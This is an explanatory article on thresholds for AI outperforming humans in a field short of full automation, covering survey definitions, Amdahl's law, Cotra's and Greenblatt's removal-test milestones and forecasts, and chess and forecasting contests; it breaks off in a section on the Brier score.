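# When AI outperforms humans collectively in a field: thresholds short of full automation

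## What full automation means, and why weaker thresholds are used

A field of work is fully automated when machines can do all of it without people, at little or no loss. Well before that point, artificial intelligence (AI) may contribute more to the field than its human workers do. For example, a software company could depend more on its AI systems than on its engineers but still need the engineers for a few decisions each week. Forecasters and AI companies have proposed several thresholds to mark points like this. These are useful because anyone who waits for full automation will respond late, since a single part of the work that is hard to automate can delay it until long after most of the consequences people care about have arrived.

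### Tasks, jobs and domains

Some of the disagreement about automation comes from comparing pieces of work of different sizes. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as milking a cow or fixing one fault in a program. A job, or occupation, combines many tasks with responsibility for deciding which to do next and for how they turn out. A domain is a whole field of work with a shared output, such as farming, chess or AI research. Success at one size doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. A milking machine is better at milking than any person, but a dairy farm that uses milking machines still needs a farmer, and farming includes a lot of work that doesn't involve cows.

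Whether AI could do a task is also a separate question from whether anyone uses it for that task. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks only whether AI could do it. In its surveys, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). By that definition, a domain could be fully automatable while people still did all the work in it. Deployment usually comes later than ability. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* attributes the lag to regulation and general friction, but adds that employers will sometimes bring AI in before it is ready.

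Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI forecasting newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of AI systems that might be able to build and maintain power plants by operating robots, while people still do that work because nobody has handed it over. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to keep the grid running because the robots would not already be in place. Cotra still prefers milestones that depend on deployment. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work as soon as they can, so the lag between capability and deployment in that industry would be short, perhaps a couple of years. It would be risky to extend this forecast to hospitals or courts.

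"Better than humans" can mean better than the typical worker, the best individual, a team, or everyone in the field together. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, uses the typical worker, defined as the median person paid to do a given task in 2019. A world champion is much harder to beat, but still has only one person's skills and time. A team can divide the work and catch its members' mistakes. The whole field includes all of its specialists, even the one person who knows the answer to an obscure question.

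AI would not necessarily pass these four comparators in order, because an AI system can run in many copies at once. If AI translated only as well as a typical translator, enough copies could still produce more usable translation than all human translators combined, since translated pages add up. But a million copies of a typical mathematician might never find a proof that only the best mathematician could find. Whether AI passes the best individual before or after it passes everyone together therefore depends on the field, and particularly on whether a greater quantity of work can make up for lower quality.

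### Two definitions and the years between them

AI Impacts has asked researchers about full automation in two ways. The task version is about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation version is about "full automation of labor", which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both versions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

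These definitions require machines to do every item on the list better and more cheaply than people. That is more than a domain would need to run without people at no loss, since machines would only have to match people overall. Neither form specifies which human workers are meant, so respondents had to decide which workers to compare machines with.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automatable by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. The resulting dates are often called medians, though neither is the middle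 respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so the exact years deserve less weight than the distance between them.

That gap is 69 years, and it is hard to explain by any real difference between the two events. An occupation is either one large task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap must come from how people read them.

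This could happen in several ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, so people answering the occupation question could allow for wars or bans. The occupation question also came at the end of a series. Respondents had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named "Computer and Mathematical" work, which is their own field. Having just thought about such a hard case, they would plausibly give a later date for all occupations. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two further misreadings. People may consider physical work only when they think about occupations, not tasks, or they may take "automation of labor" to mean employers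 actually replacing their staff, despite being instructed otherwise.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which of these explains the gap, and the surveys can't separate the explanations because the two question forms differ in several ways at once. There is some evidence of how much wording alone can change forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the event by a given year. For the task question, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34, so changing the format without changing the event can double the forecast wait. Between the task form and the occupation form, the wait roughly quadruples, from 24 years to 93. Given the doubling from format, it seems plausible that wording and question order could cause a difference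 of that size, though it would be a large effect.

Another result favours the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance during their time in it, and a simple projection from their answers gives a median of 19 years to reach human level. This is close to the task forecast and far from the occupation forecast. But the projection is for separate areas of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

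The gap appears in other years' surveys too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, already put the occupation form 122 years away, and the two forms were more than sixty years apart in each of the first three rounds. AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates are now earlier, at 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. That narrows the gap to 56 years, but the waits from the time of the survey are 18 and 74 years, so the second is still about four times the first.

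Respondents gave the new dates in December 2024, before any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. About 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio reports the survey team's caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists both selection and framing among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The figures are best read as what academic researchers thought at the end of 2024, and they depend heavily, for unexplained reasons, on how the question is asked.

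OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more loosely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses "most" instead of "every" and has no condition about cost, which makes the threshold easier to reach but much harder to recognise. Most of the work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and the humans could be typical workers or the best ones. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, arguing that people did useful things the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. More broadly, she complains that phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" let people who expect very different futures believe that they agree.

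### Bottlenecks

The difference between automating "most" parts of a piece of work and "every" part matters because even one remaining part can be a bottleneck, which limits total output however fast the other parts become. The standard way to calculate this effect is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about the gains from running processors in parallel.

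Take a project that needs 100 hours of human work, and suppose that AI takes over 90 of those hours and does them 10 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9. The other 10 hours stay as they were, so the project now takes 19 hours, and 100 divided by 19 is about 5.3. In general, if p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then the speed-up S of the whole is

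S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The term p/s is the time the AI's part still takes, and 1 − p is the time everything else takes. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). With 90% of the work automated, the project can go at most 10 times faster, even if the AI's part takes no time. The table gives the total speed-up for a few other cases.

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | That part runs 10 times faster | That part runs 100 times faster | That part takes no time |
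|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 5.3 in the middle row rises to 9.2 if the AI becomes ten times faster again, or if it does 99% of the work instead of 90%. After that, more speed on the 90% adds almost nothing, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from automating the last tenth. If we count work by hours, AI that did 51% of the work instantly would meet a literal reading of OpenAI's definition. It would make the economy's existing work go about twice as fast, which would be an enormous change by historical standards but still far short of what full automation might bring.

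Amdahl's law describes a fixed amount of work, in fixed proportions, with the parts done one after another. Real fields are more flexible. When one part of the work gets cheaper, people do more of it. For example, a team that can have programs written for almost nothing will build ten versions and keep the best instead of debating a single design. That can raise the value of the output by more than the formula implies. People whose tasks AI has taken over can also move to the slow part, which helps if that work can be divided among more people.

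Other omissions make the formula overstate the speedup instead. People may have to check the AI's output, which adds to the human share. Some bottlenecks, such as a growing season, involve no labour, so freeing up staff doesn't shorten them. The value of p is also easy to get wrong because it is a share of time, not of tasks. If AI can do nine out of ten tasks on a list, those nine may not have taken up 90% of the hours. In practice, the formula is more useful for showing how sensitive the overall speedup is to the remaining work than for predicting the speed of any actual field.

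### Four ways to set a lower threshold

Some thresholds below full automation are based on the share of tasks that AI can do. *Forecasting AI Progress*, for example, requires machines to be able to do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into their component activities. Fixing both the list and the year is useful because work changes as AI improves. Second Thoughts gives the example of open-source software projects, which keep public lists of requested changes. If AI can handle a request, someone will use it to do so, and the request leaves the list. The share of open requests that AI can handle would then stay near zero however good AI became. A fixed list avoids this problem, but over time it becomes a less accurate picture of the work that people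 actually do. The 90% threshold also gives no special weight to bottlenecks, which may all be in the remaining 10% of tasks.

A threshold can instead refer to speed-up, meaning how many times faster work goes with AI than with some baseline set of tools. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use such a measure to forecast when AI will automate coding at the leading AI companies. They estimate how many times faster AI makes the software engineers there, subtract 1 to leave only the gain, work out how quickly that gain doubles, and extend the trend. Speed-up reflects bottlenecks within the activity measured, but it can mislead if that activity is too small a part of the work. Engineers who write code five times faster do not make their company's research five times faster unless coding was nearly all of the research. The measured speed-up also depends on whether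 the baseline is last year's tools or no AI at all.

Matching a particular kind of worker is an easier threshold to picture. Second Thoughts proposes watching for when AI displaces Google's level-3 engineers, then its level-4 engineers, and so on for any occupation. Outsiders may be able to see this happen, since it takes place in the labour market. But displacement lags behind ability for the reasons given earlier, and employers may keep a job title while changing the role to focus on whatever AI still does badly. Replacing one kind of worker is also far short of outproducing a field in which many kinds work together.

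The remaining approach is the removal test, a thought experiment that compares a domain's output without its humans to its output without its AIs. Cotra uses it to define three thresholds: adequacy, parity and supremacy. Lifland and colleagues use it to define an "automated coder". If the leading AI company had to choose, it would fire its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. The test compares AI with everyone in the domain at once, and it doesn't require AI to be better at everything.

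The 100-hour project shows how this measure can differ from the others. The project takes 19 hours with people and AI together, and 100 without AI. How long it takes without people depends on how AI would handle the last tenth of the work. If AI cannot do that part at all, the project never finishes, and the people are indispensable. If AI can do it but needs five times as long as people would, those 10 hours become 50 and the project takes 59. Losing the AI would then add 81 hours and losing the people only 40, even though AI is much worse than people at a tenth of the work. Losing the people would add more time than losing the AI only if AI took more than about nine times as long as people on that tenth. In all these cases, 90% of the work is automated and the speed-up is 5.3, so neither figure shows whether the domain could better do without AI or without people. That depends on how badly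 AI would do the work that people still do, which employers seldom have any reason to find out.

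## Thresholds set by imagining the humans or the AIs removed

Cotra defined adequacy, parity and supremacy in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post in Planned Obsolescence from the first months of 2026. It must be later than 14 January, because it revises predictions that she made on that day. It is also earlier than Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used her definitions for forecasts of his own that spring. ("SWE" is short for software engineering.)

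One of the January predictions concerned the "full automation" of AI research, which covers all the work of developing better AI systems, from ideas and code to training and evaluation. Cotra's test was whether the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and have its technical progress slow by less than 25%. She acknowledged that 25% was arbitrary, but thought such choices matter a lot because, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her three thresholds are points on the same scale that have some meaning of their own.

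### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's main example is farming. If nobody could do any farm work, the ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle, and people would starve just as their ancestors would have. Removing the humans would therefore eliminate 100% of output, and Cotra claims this is and always has been true of every major sector of the economy. Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce something without anyone to operate them, so the loss would be less than 100%, though still catastrophic.

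AI reaches parity in a domain when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. Humans may still be better at many important parts of the work at that point, so losing them would also slow progress. AI reaches supremacy when removing the humans would increase output.

The share of output lost by removing the people and the share lost by removing the machines need not add up to 100%. Cotra estimates that giving up farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90%, while removing the farmers would cut them by 100%. Her explanation is that people and machines are complements. Most of a wheat harvest needs both a driver and a combine harvester, so it is lost if either is removed, and it counts towards both losses. The sum can also be less than 100%. If people and AI could each do most of the work without the other, removing either would reduce output only a little.

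The thresholds are easier to compare in symbols. Let Y(H, A) be the output of a domain with its human workforce H and its AI systems A, and put a zero in place of whichever is missing. Then the conditions are:

- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0
- Parity: Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, 0)
- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A)

Removing the AIs reduces output by Y(H, A) − Y(H, 0), and removing the people reduces it by Y(H, A) − Y(0, A). Parity requires the first loss to be at least as large as the second. Y(H, A) cancels, which leaves Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, 0). (Cotra's wording requires the first loss to be strictly larger, so a tie would not count.) Parity therefore doesn't depend on how much people and AIs produce together. It depends on how much each would produce without the other, and both of those situations are hypothetical.

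Y has to mean output for a given budget. Cotra's example is chess, where she measures output in games won per dollar. Without a fixed budget, AI systems could ignore the people around them and do no worse than they would alone, so supremacy could arise only where people actively got in the way. With one, money spent on wages can't also buy computing power. AI systems also lose time when they have to wait for someone's approval.

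### An invented field at each stage

Suppose people and AI systems together maintain the world's accounting software, and their output is the number of faults they repair each week. The table sets their joint output at 100 at every stage, so the other figures are percentages of it. It includes Cotra's 25% threshold and a stricter one used by Greenblatt, who counts automation as full when firing all the humans would slow things down by only about 5%.

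| Stage | Output of AI alone | Output of people alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is only a tool | 0 | 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Adequacy | 2 | 50 | 98% | 50% |
| Parity | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Cotra's full automation | 76 | 20 | 24% | 80% |
| Greenblatt's full automation | 95 | 10 | 5% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 104 | 5 | gain of 4% | 95% |

At the start, AI suggests repairs, but people have to choose, test and install them. At adequacy, AI working alone makes two repairs for every hundred it would make with people. At parity, the field would still lose more than half of its output if the people left, which is far from what most of us would call automation.

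In the table, the output of people alone falls from 80% to 5% of the joint total. This can happen without people getting any worse, because the joint total grows. If they could always repair 40 faults a week without AI, the joint totals would be 50, 80, 100, 200, 400 and 800.

Cotra describes her 25% line as somewhat beyond parity, and in the table it is, but a field can meet the line without reaching parity. If people and AI together produce 100, AI alone could produce 80, and people alone could produce 90, then removing the people would cut output by 20%, which is within her line, while removing the AI would cut it by only 10%. This can happen only where AI speeds the field up by less than a third.

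In her January post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described how she imagined work at the 25% threshold. Human researchers would set broad goals, each requiring several years of a person's work, such as finding training methods that let models learn more from the same data. Thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own, would then run dozens of experiments to pursue each goal. People would still choose the direction of research, and Cotra's claim is only that the company could lose them without slowing down much.

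### What people have left when the AI is gone

Greenblatt imagines returning to AI from 2020 instead of removing AI entirely. In his version, a domain reaches parity when it would be better to fire all the humans working in it than to go back to the older AI, so the condition becomes Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, A₂₀₂₀).

This makes a large difference in fields that can't run without computers. In screening card payments for fraud, for example, software checks each payment in a fraction of a second, and no staff could check millions of them by hand. If A includes that software, Y(H, 0) is close to zero, and almost anything the software can do unattended is enough for parity. The field would have reached parity years ago, although nobody would think that AI had overtaken its workforce in any interesting sense. A field in which neither people nor AI could produce anything alone would even meet the condition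 with "≥", because both outputs would be zero. Cotra's strict wording excludes that tie, but AI would meet the strict condition too if it could produce even a tiny amount alone.

Under Greenblatt's baseline, the fraud analysts keep the software of 2020, which already caught a lot of fraud. Today's AI, working without human help, would have to do better than the analysts and that software together.

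AI research has the same problem in an extreme form, because researchers with no AI at all would have nothing to study. Cotra's restatement of parity in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026) also avoids this problem. In this version, AI research reaches parity once losing its AI agents would hurt the leading company more than losing its entire technical staff. Removing only the agents would presumably leave the researchers with their other software and the models they are working on.

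It's not entirely clear what the people would lose. AI companies use existing models to write and grade training data for new ones. If going back to 2020 rules this out, the researchers lose a training method as well as their assistants, so their output falls further and parity comes sooner. If only the agents are removed, the researchers might keep the method. A fixed year does keep the baseline from moving. If the baseline were always last year's AI, the loss from going back would cover only one year's improvement, however capable AI had become.

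Cotra imagines removing the technical staff, while Greenblatt removes everyone at the leading company who knows how to program or has done machine learning research. Removing this wider group prevents the company from giving the work to a manager who used to be an engineer. Both tests apply to a single company, which could pass before the whole field could because it could keep learning from the published work of rivals that had kept their staff. When Cotra discusses adequacy, she imagines all humans being unable to do AI research, which is a harder test.

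### Measuring output after the removal

The result of a removal test also depends on how long after the removal someone measures output. The day after all the humans left an AI company, training runs already under way would continue, and progress might look almost normal. In early 2026, Cotra thought that giant teams of agents would then get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she allowed that tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. The same AI systems could look adequate after a day, inadequate after two months and adequate again after five years. Neither author specifies how long to wait before measuring output in AI research.

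Measuring output too soon after the humans or the AIs are removed makes parity look closer than it is. The AI systems' output starts too high because they can still use the plans, working code and half-finished experiments that the people left behind. The people's output starts too low because they have to work with code they didn't write, using skills they may not have practised for a while. Over a year, the AI systems' uncorrected mistakes would build up, while the people would adapt to working without AI. A longer period therefore makes parity harder to reach, and is probably a better test.

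A threshold of this kind must also specify whether the workers who remain, human or AI, may reorganise. In his version of parity for the physical industries behind AI, Greenblatt allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories, provided that the AI itself doesn't improve in the meantime. This condition is hard to apply to AI research, because its output is better AI. AI systems that made even slow progress alone would become a better workforce, so a loss of 60% in the first year might shrink to 20% by the third.

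Output also needs a definition. Cotra's January test used the rate of progress on relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Benchmarks are convenient, but they favour work that a program can check, and AI systems are unusually good at such work. Greenblatt raised his estimate of this effect after some of his forecasts turned out badly wrong. He looked at the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. He compared this length for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas with the length for the test suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities and where Cotra now works. He had expected the length for the software tasks to be about 4 times that for METR's suite, but his new estimate was about 20 times, and he thought well over 100 was plausible.

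Greenblatt explains that AI can write tests for its own program and revise it until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Where no quick, easy test exists, bad decisions do more harm, and he thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. An AI company without people might therefore keep raising its benchmark scores for some time after it had stopped producing the ideas needed for later progress.

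Cotra doubts that anyone will notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would bother to hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. But researchers can run small trials. Greenblatt gave AI agents a research problem on which others had already made most of the easy improvements. He tentatively judged that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. They were not very good at finding ideas, choosing which to investigate or deciding how much effort each deserved, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

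On that one problem, Y(0, A) was above zero. But Greenblatt had chosen the problem, and in a domain without humans, AI would have to choose the problems and notice when a line of work was not making progress. In his separate trials on large software projects, he spent an hour or two writing guidance in advance and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going. Success on many separate problems would make adequacy more likely but would not establish it for the whole field.

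Parity is harder still to observe, because it depends on what would happen if the humans were removed and if the AIs were removed, and no sensible company would choose to do either. An outage at an AI provider shows how people manage without AI, but only for the first few hours, when the result is most misleading. Supremacy is the exception, because a company that could get more done by letting people go would have a strong commercial reason to find that out.

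### Whether parity makes progress much faster

It would be natural to assume that a field at parity must be moving far faster than it did before AI. How much faster depends on how the contributions of people and AI combine. In the simplest case they add, so that

Y(H, A) = Y(H, 0) + Y(0, A)

At parity, the AI's term is at least as large as the people's, so joint output is at least double what the people would produce alone. This speed-up is relative to people with no AI, or with only the AI available in 2020. Most of the gain would have arrived gradually before parity, so progress need not jump when the field reaches it.

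The speed-up at parity is larger than two if people and AI make each other more productive, as in the accounting software example, where it is 2.5. It is smaller if they duplicate each other's work or compete for the same resources. Suppose progress grows with the square root of total research labour. AI systems that supply as much labour as people then double the total but raise progress by only about 41%. Or suppose the field is short of computing power for its experiments, and either workforce could use nearly all of it. People alone might produce 90, AI alone 90, and both together 100, so the field would be at parity with a speed-up of only 11%.

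Cotra expects progress in AI to accelerate massively once AI research reaches parity, and to reach supremacy within about another year. Her argument also needs the premise that at parity there will effectively be millions of researchers working on AI, up from thousands today. The definition of parity doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that the AIs together are worth at least as much as the people together. If a company had 5,000 researchers and a million AI agents, the agents could reach parity with each contributing one two-hundredth of what a person does. If each agent were as good as a person, and their contributions added up, the agents would be worth 200 times as much as the staff, and the company would have passed parity long before.

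Bottlenecks may explain how Cotra's two claims fit together. As long as AI can't do some essential part of research, even a million agents produce almost nothing without people. Once AI can do that part, even badly, the number of agents starts to matter, and a modest improvement in AI's weakest skill could take the field from well below parity to well above it. Parity would then be a sign that the last serious bottleneck was easing. The same change would let the large AI workforce already in place make rapid progress, so parity and the acceleration would arrive close together.

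This seems plausible for AI research, but only if many workers with modest judgement can replace a few with good judgement. Greenblatt has some evidence that they can. He thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend much on new ideas, and he expects that very fast engineers would speed it up a lot even without great research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In his own projects, he often made up for the agents' poor taste by having them work much more thoroughly, in effect doing more low-value work. That approach would be expensive when each experiment needs a lot of computing power.

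A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* was more doubtful about what the successes with software meant, arguing that a giant team of people could complete many of the tasks even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the rest of the project. For example, someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, check how the original behaves, fix that one thing and leave. AI that does well on such projects may do much worse on research that can't be divided like this. Greenblatt broadly agreed. He thought the key question was how much AI could accomplish if the work had to be heavily divided but far more labour was available, and he said he was pretty uncertain about the answer for the tasks that matter.

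Another commenter suggested that current AI mostly helps researchers reach results that are already close. On this view, an advance that would have come in 2029 without AI might come in 2028, but one that would have come in 2035 would still take until 2034 or 2035. If so, AI could contribute more than people to everyday work in the field while the field's biggest advances arrived only slightly early.

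### Forecasts for AI research

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would meet her 25% line by the end of the year. She thought then that a company without its technical staff would basically come to a halt. In *Six Milestones* she expected adequacy within the next couple of years, and wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn it had already happened. She thought parity could follow a couple of years after adequacy. Greenblatt reports that she gave parity a 50% chance of happening by early 2030.

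Greenblatt's own median was early 2031. He gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for full automation on his 5% line, up from around 15% before his update. He updated mainly because AI had completed software tasks that would take people months or years, several new models had exceeded his expectations, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He warned that his numbers were unstable, and had moved them towards later dates in the week before he published.

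His probabilities for parity and for the 5% line are only four percentage points apart. In the invented field, these stages were very different, since AI alone produced 40 at parity and 95 at the 5% line. He puts them close together because he expects AI to speed up its own development, so a field would not stay at parity for long. Cotra similarly wrote in Planned Obsolescence in August that parity and her 25% line would probably arrive at similar times, and that her forecasts were too noisy to separate them. Anyone who expects AI to take over research slowly should put these dates much further apart.

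Greenblatt also forecast the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines by a removal test that covers only software engineering. A reader pointed out that Greenblatt considered it more likely than AI research parity by every date in his forecast. This is to be expected if coding is among the parts of AI research that AI does best.

Cotra has reviewed her January predictions twice. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In August she scored ten predictions about specific tasks and found that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for milestones such as parity, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, which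 also makes them easier for AI. Her caution seems right, since AI was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research "perhaps somewhere around 2031, 2030". That date is close to his spring median for parity, although full automation is the more demanding threshold.

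METR has since reported on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in response (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians from the spring predate the report, so they may well be out of date.

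The report is weaker evidence about parity than about speed. If human and AI contributions simply added together, a doubling that came mostly from AI would put AI near parity, especially since AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. But if the agents still depend on people for direction, they are more like tractors, which multiplied farm output but would produce nothing without farmers. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to know how the agents perform when people stop directing them.

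### Why two medians can be further apart than the events

Greenblatt also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI, by which he means AI that beats the best human experts at remote work, including any reasonably important field of research. His median date for TEDAI is about 3.5 years after his median date for AI research parity, yet his median estimate of the time between the two events is only about 1.75 years. Both figures can be right because waiting times like these are lopsided. A milestone expected in five years can arrive at most five years early, but it can be decades late.

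For example, suppose that parity is equally likely to take 3, 5 or 15 years, and that TEDAI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 6 years later, regardless of how long parity took. The median wait for parity is 5 years, and the median delay between parity and TEDAI is 2 years. The table gives the total wait for TEDAI in each of the nine equally likely cases.

| Years until parity | TEDAI 1 year later | TEDAI 2 years later | TEDAI 6 years later |
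|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 15 | 16 | 17 | 21 |

The median time to parity is 5 years and the median delay is 2, which add up to 7. But three of the nine totals are shorter than 7 years and five are longer, and the median total is 9. The medians for parity and TEDAI are therefore 4 years apart, twice the median delay.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.75 years is also shorter because it covers only the cases in which parity arrives before 2035. He thinks progress after early parity is likely to be fast, so excluding the late cases also excludes many of the long delays. For parity in mid-2028, he would expect a smaller gap to TEDAI. A reader who subtracted his median date for parity from his median date for TEDAI would conclude that there will probably be more than three years to prepare between the two, about twice his own estimate for parity before 2035.

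## Chess and forecasting contests, where human help can be tested

People, AI systems, and people working with AI can all enter a contest with an objective score. Comparing their results is about as close as anyone has come to a removal test. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons, and over the years the human partner went from winning tournaments to adding nothing measurable. In forecasting, where entrants give probabilities for future events, AI caught up with the best human forecasters only in 2026, and they may still be able to improve its forecasts.

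### How people stopped improving chess computers

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than human players, as The New Atlantis describes. But for years after 1997, a person with a computer could play better than a computer alone.

In the "freestyle" chess tournaments of the 2000s, players could use computers and consult colleagues during games. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, entered the first of these in 2005, but both went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Three of the four were grandmasters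 with computers and human helpers (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*), but the winners were two modestly rated amateurs from New England. At around the same time, a larger version of Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams (IEEE Spectrum, *Rise of the Machines*). So two amateurs with computers could finish ahead of a machine similar to one that could beat a top grandmaster.

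This advantage soon shrank. A team using the Hydra hardware won the second tournament, ahead of a German human-computer team. At a tournament in 2006, three copies of the chess engine Rybka, playing without human help, reached the tie-breaks but did not qualify for the final, according to the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, who took part. By the sixth tournament, in 2007, Rybka running alone on 32 processors came first in the qualifying event, and only a few experienced human players also qualified (Nickel, in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). These results don't isolate what the people contributed, because entrants brought different computers. An engine on 32 processors might beat a person with a laptop even if that person could have improved the engine's play.

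Correspondence chess gives better evidence for the years that followed. Players have days to consider each move, the rules allow engines, and most serious players can afford a powerful computer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he could still win by research a few years before he became the 32nd world correspondence champion. In a 2017 game against the Russian champion, he played a new twelfth move that he had prepared well before the game started. Engines had missed its strength because, in a shallow search, Black seems to win a piece. The move was his own idea, and it took a deeper search to confirm that White was winning. If people mainly help by telling the computer which lines are worth analysing, as *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests with low confidence, then the last useful human skill in chess was something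 like research taste.

Edwards thinks engines that evaluate positions with neural networks changed this in about two years. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win. In one game from the final, he found a long plan that the engines could not find, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

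On this evidence, people stopped being useful partners to chess engines between 2017 and 2023, probably late in that period, and earlier in fast games. However, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claims that human-computer players have made discoveries that no engine has, though its author was recommending a database of their analysis. Draws are also imperfect evidence. If sound play by both sides leads to a draw, a good human idea and a useless one will produce the same result. Games between engines have the same problem, and The Spectator Australia notes that their main championship starts games from risky, unbalanced positions so that one side can win. Starting from such positions would also better test whether a person still adds anything to an engine.

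In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls chess an example of supremacy partly because of cost. She accepts that a human-computer team can still draw against an engine if the person defers to the machine on every move, but the person then adds only expense. The writer Gwern treats this as a further stage after "superhuman" in an obituary for human-computer chess, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Chess reached that stage roughly a quarter of a century after Deep Blue's victory.

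### The Brier score and why averages do well

Forecasts are harder to score than chess games, because a forecast of 70% isn't necessarily wrong if the event fails to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, with f as the forecast and o as the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), it is

Brier score = (f − o)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If the event really has probability p, a forecast of f will on average score

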